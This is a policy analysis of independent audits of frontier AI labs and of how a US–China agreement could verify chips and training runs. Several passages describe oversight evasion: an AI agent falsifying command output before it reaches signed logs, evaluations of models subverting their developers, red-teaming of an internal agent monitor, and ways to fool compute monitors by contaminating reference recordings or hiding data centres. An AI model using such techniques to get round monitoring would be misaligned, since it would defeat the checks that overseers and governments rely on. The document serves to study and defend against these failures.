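Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*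 (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

Illinois law requires the developer to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Carahsoft puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum fine for a company with revenue of €20 billion would be €600 million, so a large developer faces much smaller penalties in Illinois.

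Another weakness, according to DLA Piper (2026), is that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Developers must keep it while they deploy the model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general might be able to obtain it in an investigation. California's complaint about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas suggests that this could be slow.

An Illinois auditor can also find full compliance at a company whose own standards are low. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover, including cybersecurity, catastrophic risk and the internal use of models. If developers may set their own thresholds, as in California, the audit will mainly establish whether a company keeps its promises. That still has some value because the audit could reveal, for example, that a company ignored alerts it had promised to respond to.

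On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that concern AI auditors rather than the companies they audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of "independent verification organisations", which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator McNerney. The office's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the state must certify such organisations by January 2028. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The March draft, as summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), also prohibited conflicts of interest and made the state responsible for handling reports of misconduct.

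Illinois requires developers to be audited but has no list of approved auditors. California will have approved verifiers, but developers won't have to use them. The two systems could work together if a developer hired a California-certified verifier that also met Illinois's independence rules. DLA Piper adds that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft federal bill that includes independent audits.

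### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks over the terms, who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

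Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

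Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. A favourable review from SecureBio will be weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have stopped SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable review.

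OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The evaluators may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire will study the models' internals. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Evaluators can answer an agreed question well with access tied to that question, but with an employee's access they may also find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

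Apollo's assessment is the most clearly specified. Its team of six will spend four months on four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not draw out subversion, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction guards against publishing rumours but makes it harder to report events that only employees know about.

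Employees are also likely to tell outside evaluators less if they think that talking to them could get them fired. In October OpenAI fired three people who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

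In an earlier trial of inside access, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. According to METR (2026), this uncovered several new vulnerabilities, and a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October, with a Redwood researcher, also uncovered some. An evaluator who could only query a public model could not have run these tests.

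### The White House Accord

The one-page Accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses both, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the agreement creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it.

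The sharpest criticism comes from a former negotiator of security agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the former negotiator argues that the Accord leaves others to create these conditions. The companies write that they "believe" each firm "should" adopt the controls, a statement nobody can prove false. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly and set standards.

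*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes another sentence with slightly stronger wording: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But this wording doesn't make the promise verifiable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* confirms that the document names no common auditor or method of testing, so one company could hire a consultant to examine a single control for a week while another gave evaluators six months of access, and both could claim to have complied.

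Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the Accord as a significant step because every major American lab had committed to several layers of audit and review. National Law Review argues more persuasively that detailed technical rules can soon become obsolete, and that the signatories have accepted the principle, familiar from banking, that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. The Accord also says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. These points support building on the Accord, but they don't answer the objection about verification. OpenAI has presented its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord, although Altman had promised embedded evaluators 17 days before he signed it.

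### Keeping secrets while letting auditors in

On-site review keeps the material on the company's premises. METR's staff work on Anthropic's machines, which makes data harder to copy and leaks easier to trace. Reuters reports that the labs also discussed having their employees watch evaluators work. That would protect secrets but make frank interviews almost impossible, and METR has asked to interview staff privately.

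A secure remote environment can protect the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train its next model to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind in which, according to the company's staff, Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. The staff expect this to be most useful for cybersecurity tests and for tests by governments, which may not want to show a company their classified questions.

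Signed logs let an auditor rely on records without watching every event. The computer that records an event adds the hash of the previous entry and signs the result. Editing or deleting an entry later breaks the chain of hashes, which the auditor can detect by keeping a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. But if an AI agent falsifies the output of a command before the computer records it, the computer will sign the false output. METR argued in October that companies should therefore protect their logging tools as carefully as their most sensitive systems.

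Redactions in a published report can hide either trade secrets or embarrassments. METR addresses this problem by reading the original and telling the public whether the missing parts matter. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew partly on a version with five passages that the public could not read, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. In the pilot at four companies in February and March 2026, each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the report but had no editorial control, according to METR (2026). METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is easier than trusting the audited company.

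Hackers can also target auditors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. An auditor that works for several labs and takes away copies of their material would be a much more attractive target for spies, which is a good reason to leave the material with the labs.

### Who chooses, who pays and who is qualified

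Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois addresses part of this problem. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one the next year.

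Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. This business tie makes the conflict of interest worse. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties.

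Non-profits have less at stake commercially. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but it also used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Credits are a smaller problem than fees because METR can spend them only on computing, but an investigator that needs them still depends on the company it is investigating. A regulator could avoid most of these conflicts of interest by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on developers.

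Money would not immediately produce enough qualified people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and compared METR's team with the much larger teams of examiners at big banks. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both reactions are reasonable, since six people can investigate a few questions thoroughly but can't vouch for a whole company. The labs also discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would make the shortage worse.

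There is also little agreement on what an auditor should do. Illinois requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, but those standards were developed for finance and cybersecurity. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both the companies and outside evaluators consider the science far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Developers are helping to define the auditor's role, for example with OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). They know the technology best, but if audited firms write the standard, they are likely to omit whatever they find most inconvenient.

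Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how an audit can reassure people without testing much. A developer hires a firm to examine a narrow set of controls, some of which that firm helped design. Customers then take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial ties and a clear statement of what the audit did not cover. She runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from such rules, but the recommendations are sound.

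One proposal is to grade the audits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026, defined four "AI Assurance Levels" in a paper with 47 co-authors. MINT Research reports that the paper treats deep, secure access to non-public information as necessary for credible audits. Customers could use a grade to judge how thorough an audit was, as long as the grade reflected what the auditor saw and not just how long the audit took. An auditor who had only queried a public model could then not claim the same level of assurance as one who had read the training records and interviewed staff. Because the grade would not reflect the audit's findings, an audit at the highest level could still conclude that a developer's safeguards were poor.

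## Finding the chips covered by a possible US–China agreement

If the United States and China agreed to disclose or limit their most powerful AI training, each would have to check the other's compliance itself. An auditor who suspects a company of hiding something can turn to a regulator or a court, at least where the law requires audits, but the two countries have no such authority above them. To check compliance, each would first have to know where the other's chips were.

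### Why neither side would rely on trust

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for War on the Rocks, describes a hypothetical agreement between the two countries. Each would promise to declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of computing on specified chips, and to let monitors follow those runs. National laws would require developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that are hard to alter. A joint technical body would compare the records with inventories of chips and ask to visit a site if they didn't match.

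An agreement to disclose training runs would give the US and China warning of each other's progress without limiting it. A government that knows what its rival is training has less reason to fear the worst and rush into an emergency effort. But each government would also have a reason to lie, because it could hide a run and still learn its rival's plans.

A cap on training would make cheating even more tempting, because a side that complied would fall behind one that cheated. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that without verification, each signatory has an incentive to assume the others are cheating and to cheat too.

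### What the two governments have agreed so far

No such agreement exists, and the talks so far have had much smaller aims. The only round before 2026 took place in Geneva in 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that it made no meaningful progress and that Foreign Ministry officials, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation.

Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the US did not at first issue a matching statement. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

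In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. They asked the US government to help build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In this kind of research, AI systems do the work of developing better ones.

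Trump and Xi agreed in September on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, but the US statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", and promises the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November". The quoted passages contain no commitment to declare training runs or accept inspections.

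On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

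Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer and reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Neither leader could easily check from outside whether the other was keeping such a promise, which may partly explain why it was easy to make.

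By late November, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange went beyond the leaders' conversation. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Three tasks for anyone counting chips

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, gives the clearest account of what monitors would have to do. An agreement sets a compute threshold, and monitors then have to cover every group of AI chips that could exceed it. This involves three tasks:

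- keeping monitored chips within the rules, so that no facility under supervision breaks the agreement
- bringing new chips under monitoring, so that each one goes from the factory to a supervised facility
- finding hidden chips, which a government left out of its declaration when the agreement began

If all new chips are monitored, inspectors only have to search for the stock that was already hidden when the agreement began. Otherwise, they have to keep searching indefinitely for newly hidden chips.

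Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitors could already keep known chips within the rules. Inspectors would use cameras, measurements and repeat calculations to check what the chips are doing, and if doubts remained, they could cut the power to the whole site. Cutting the power would certainly stop a forbidden run, but a government is unlikely to let foreigners switch off data centres that its economy or armed forces rely on. Much therefore depends on whether the checks work.

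### Counting new chips at a few factories

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

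Monitors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to installation. They could also compare the records of different suppliers. For example, an H100 contains five working stacks of memory, so a million H100s need five million stacks. If the memory companies had delivered 5.5 million, someone would have to account for the other 500,000, which is enough for another 100,000 chips. As a last resort, governments could halt production at a small number of plants.

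China's efforts to make its own chips make covered chips harder to find, because processors from Chinese factories need not pass through TSMC. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to build up domestic production, though he thought they were many years behind. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. But the operator of a known factory could still understate its output, and to check, foreign inspectors would need access to one of China's most sensitive industries.

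The United States would have to accept equivalent checks, and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, and only three include inspections of chip factories. Their own analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### How hidden data centres escape detection

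Counting future chips leaves out the millions that companies have already sold. Epoch AI has tried to map these using permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located facilities holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but ownership doesn't show which building a chip is in.

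Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China without identifying the companies. Those 1.1 million matter most for a US–China agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so intelligence agencies can probably do better, but outsiders don't know by how much.

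A data centre can be identified in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and removing that much heat usually takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A row of towers stands out because the data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site a tenth of that capacity is harder to identify because it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

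The reliability figure comes from a single analysis, by Joshua Clymer in 2025. His image classifier detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. That result is consistent with a true detection rate for small sites anywhere from zero to 60%, so satellites may detect them more often than it suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the analysis does not establish the smallest data centre that anyone could find.

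The time a site needs for a forbidden run shows how much this limit matters. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.0 × 10^18 FLOP per second

A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, and one of 10^26 FLOP about 290 days. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
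|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary air-cooled chillers | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Much more of the same equipment | 3 days | 29 days |

A site just too small for satellites to find reliably could complete a training run that breaks a limit of 10^25 FLOP about once a month. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, each run would take most of a year, which would give informants and spies more time to expose the site. Several small sites could also share a run if the developer used training methods that need little communication between them.

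How hard an agreement is to verify therefore depends heavily on its compute threshold. Two of the eight proposals, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP, which would take even 100,000 H100s 290 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues set the threshold at 10^25. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, set it at 10^24, which 1,000 chips could reach in 29 days. A lower threshold prohibits a larger number of dangerous models but is harder to verify. Yet according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre contain no measures for finding hidden sites.

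Better algorithms will make the search harder. Even at the slow end of published estimates of algorithmic progress, a violation that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in about two years. The building housing them would resemble a supermarket in satellite images.

A government that wants to hide a site can conceal it better than these figures suggest. Data centres stand out in electricity records because they use power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. US officials have identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, enough for about 10 million H100s. An inspector in China would also need to get the records from the main grid companies, which the state owns. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper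 end would be difficult to conceal.

People who work at such a site may reveal it. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% for 200 people but only 18% for 20. Small sites tend to lack both kinds of evidence, because they have fewer staff and fewer visible signs. Ping-based location checks don't help much either, because they work only on registered chips that still respond.

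### Designs for a verification system

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, propose six largely independent layers of verification for activities that use thousands of AI chips over several months:

- security features built into the chips, which keep records of what the chips do
- network taps, separate devices that intercept data passing between chips
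- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence, including spies and intercepted communications

The last three need little new technology, but whether they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The chip features, taps and sensors could provide more precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems.

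They write that a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own. This is hardest to believe for hidden chips, because inspectors can't attach sensors to a data centre they haven't found. The layers that rely on people are also less independent than they look. If three methods each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a site, all three would miss it one time in eight. But a government that can keep its engineers silent may defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and make spying harder.

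MIRI's draft agreement would move AI chips into monitored facilities so that there are fewer places to watch. A coalition led by the United States and China would track any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Such a cluster draws about 16 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for an electric car. That makes it hard to detect by its power use, so the plan depends on owners handing over nearly all of their chips when the agreement begins. The low threshold would catch many efforts that a higher one would miss.

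*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, is more optimistic despite its pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some of them with existing hardware. Harack and colleagues estimate that rules on AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments make serious efforts. This seems more plausible for data centres that governments declare than for concealed ones.

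Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison brings out the practical differences between three of these designs:

| Design | Limit on training | Gathers chips in monitored facilities | Ways to find hidden sites | Kill switches in chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring above 10^22 | Yes | Satellites, aircraft, power records, human sources | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | Left open | No | Satellites, aircraft, signals intelligence, human sources | No |
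| Harack and colleagues | Left open | No | Satellites, aircraft, power records, human sources | No |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six layers of verification, while Koopmanschap and Barten use them as a first filter for large sites. Both positions are sensible, because Baker and colleagues assume that a state is trying to hide chips and Koopmanschap and Barten mostly assume that it isn't.

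Disagreement over kill switches is more serious. The switches would speed up enforcement, but a country that installed them could let its rivals disable its computing in a crisis. China already objected in 2025 to the idea that American chips might report their location. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware.

On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). It describes three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The first presumably includes inspections and interviews, the second cryptographic evidence about a computation, and the third monitoring equipment in data centres. The paper starts by turning broad aims into specific claims that someone can check, and it does not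 propose a treaty.

They also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both trust, which may be their most useful contribution. Each country's inspectors would suspect a monitoring device that the other had designed alone, however well it performed in tests.

### Three inspections or seven

Supporters of verification often cite nuclear arms control. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometer readings were not always enough to distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. According to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

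Neither number came from a technical calculation. Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious events a year, one of which was a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. If a country ran one secret test a year for ten years, the chance of catching at least one would be 46% with three annual inspections and 78% with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but even seven visits would have left some doubt, and the two governments had to decide how much they could accept.

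AI makes that decision harder. A country that wants to develop new warheads may need a series of tests, which gives its rival repeated chances to catch it, but a single successful training run produces a model the country can copy and keep. Governments may therefore need a much better chance of detecting each violation of an AI agreement, or have to accept more doubt about compliance.

Inspections also reveal secrets. Daley cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses, which the first side might exploit in a later war. An inspector at a data centre may learn how quickly a country can deploy computing power and which sites serve its intelligence agencies. A complete register of data centres would also be a list of targets for sabotage. Lawfare suggests that cryptographic methods could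 let a government prove something about its training without showing the data, but these methods would not hide the data centre's location.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. In Daley's summary, missile silos are easy to monitor because they are large, fixed and distinct from civilian buildings. Biological weapons are at the other extreme, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. AI data centres share features of both. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same machines may serve customers one day and the army the next. A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show whether its current use is civilian or military.

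The later history of the test ban gives some encouragement about monitoring technology. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, a network of stations monitors the world for nuclear explosions. The Lowy Institute notes that Australia hosts 21 of the stations, and argues that countries without leading AI companies could likewise help build verification tools for AI because they have less to gain from spying on inspected laboratories. It concedes that Beijing would not see Australia, an American ally, as neutral. Even with the monitoring network, the 1996 treaty has never entered into force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it.

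### Whether to build the tools before there is a treaty

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want governments to fund verification research now, although they are not sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They argue that a government that decides in an emergency that it needs an agreement can't wait several years for someone to develop ways to verify it. They recommend using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and having national AI institutes build the necessary skills. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification tools would let both countries control the pace of automated AI research without naively trusting each other.

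Baker and colleagues point out that a crisis can produce rapid cooperation even between enemies, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Research begun beforehand would give governments tested tools to choose from at that point, instead of only early prototypes. The research has risks, because people can also use better monitoring for surveillance and espionage, but a pilot in a few willing data centres would reveal little and need not commit anyone to a treaty.

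The same papers give good reasons not to sign a demanding treaty yet. Many of the devices that Baker and colleagues describe do not exist, and Shih and colleagues acknowledge the methods differ in maturity. If states can't rule out a hidden site with tens of thousands of chips, a low limit on training would depend on intelligence agencies or trust. A duty to declare training runs above 10^27 FLOP would be easier to check, and a mistake would do less harm than under a limit because both countries could continue training.

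The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests starting with limited exchanges about new threats and how to test for dangerous capabilities. These exchanges need little verification because each side can try the other's methods on its own models.

Some critics reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the fact that AI can greatly increase a state's power. Another analysis from their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. On this view, AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over the chips, factories, energy and talent behind it. The objection is strong against a treaty on "AI capabilities", which nobody can count, but weaker against a duty to declare large training runs, because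 inspectors would count chips, one of the inputs over which countries compete.

Other observers think politics is the main obstacle. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that September's modest results may be nearly the most the two countries can achieve, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead.

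Daley points out that if a lead of a few months could become permanent, the leading country has little reason to warn its rival, however good the monitoring is. An agreement becomes plausible only if both sides doubt that they can make a temporary lead permanent.

The evidence so far suggests that the United States and China lack an agreement more because of politics than because they have no way to verify one. Neither government's public statements suggest that it was ready to limit or declare AI training but held back because compliance couldn't be checked. Their political positions could change within weeks after a serious accident, whereas registering chips at the factory and training inspectors would take years. Inspectors would also have to find the chips that entered use before a register existed, and the number of those chips grows the longer registration is delayed.

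## Checking what declared chips compute

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare their large training runs but remain free to run models for customers. An inspector knows where a data centre is and how many chips it holds, and its operator says the chips only answer users' requests. The same chips could start training a new model overnight, and the building would look the same from outside.

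A verifier may be able to distinguish training from inference by how much power the chips draw and when, without reading anyone's data. Training takes about three times as much computing per token as inference, and during training in a large cluster, the chips have to pause after every step to exchange results. Both differences affect power draw.

The inspector could ask for the operator's code and logs instead, but few governments would show these to a rival, and a dishonest operator could falsify them. Researchers are working on four methods that require less disclosure or less trust:

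| Method | What the verifier measures | What the verifier has to trust | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signals | The current or power that chips draw | Its own sensor and the seal that protects it | Prompts, answers, code and weights |
| Recomputation | Whether a rerun gives the recorded output | The computer that does the rerun, and the completeness of the records | All content, if the rerun takes place in a sealed facility |
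| Network records | Hashes of the data entering and leaving | Physical control of the building | All content, except samples sent to a sealed facility |
| Secure hardware | Signed reports from the chips | The chip's maker and whoever holds its keys | Everything except the reported fact |

### Measuring the current of one chip

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, reports the most detailed test of a physical signal. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. The chip ran a language model with 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. The declared kinds of work were idling, reading prompts and generating answers. At other times the chip ran unrelated calculations or trained the model, either openly or in one of five disguises.

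Kimpson's method, which he calls a signature check, looks for anything that differs from the declared work:

1. The verifier records the current while the operator runs each kind of declared work.
2. A program learns from some of these recordings what declared work looks like. It can then give any five-second window of current a score for how unusual it is.
3. The verifier scores the remaining recordings and sets a threshold that 5% of their windows exceed.
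4. During monitoring, an alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The program needs no examples of training, so the verifier does not have to guess how an operator might hide it. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including the disguised kinds. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training within declared inference, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, presumably because of the previous episode. For the other 141, the median delay was 3 seconds. In 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one alarm.

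An alarm shows only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. When the chip ran undeclared calculations that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. To avoid such alarms, the operator has to declare every kind of work, even work the agreement does not restrict. This is easy for a laboratory with one small model, but much harder for a cloud company with thousands of customers. Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a long list of declared workloads.

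### How a bad recording hides training

The verifier has to make the reference recordings on the operator's chip while the operator controls what the chip is running. Some errors in these recordings would be obvious to an inspector. When Kimpson left all idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

Other errors make the monitor fail silently. The threshold is the score that 5% of the windows in the second set of recordings exceed. If the operator secretly trains for slightly more than 5% of that time, training accounts for the highest 5% of scores, and the threshold rises to the level of training. In Kimpson's data, 18 training windows out of 358, or 90 seconds in half an hour, were enough to hide one disguised run completely. Declared work scores lower than training, so it raises even fewer alarms than before, and the lack of alarms appears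 to confirm the operator's claim.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. In another test, the program learned only from recordings of the chip generating answers, but Kimpson set the threshold using idle time as well. The program scored idle time as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work.

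The verifier can look for silent failures by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test exposed the honest mistake, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the known training. It did not expose the deliberate contamination, because the contaminated monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly run training while missing the disguised run. The test therefore has to use training that resembles what an operator might hide.

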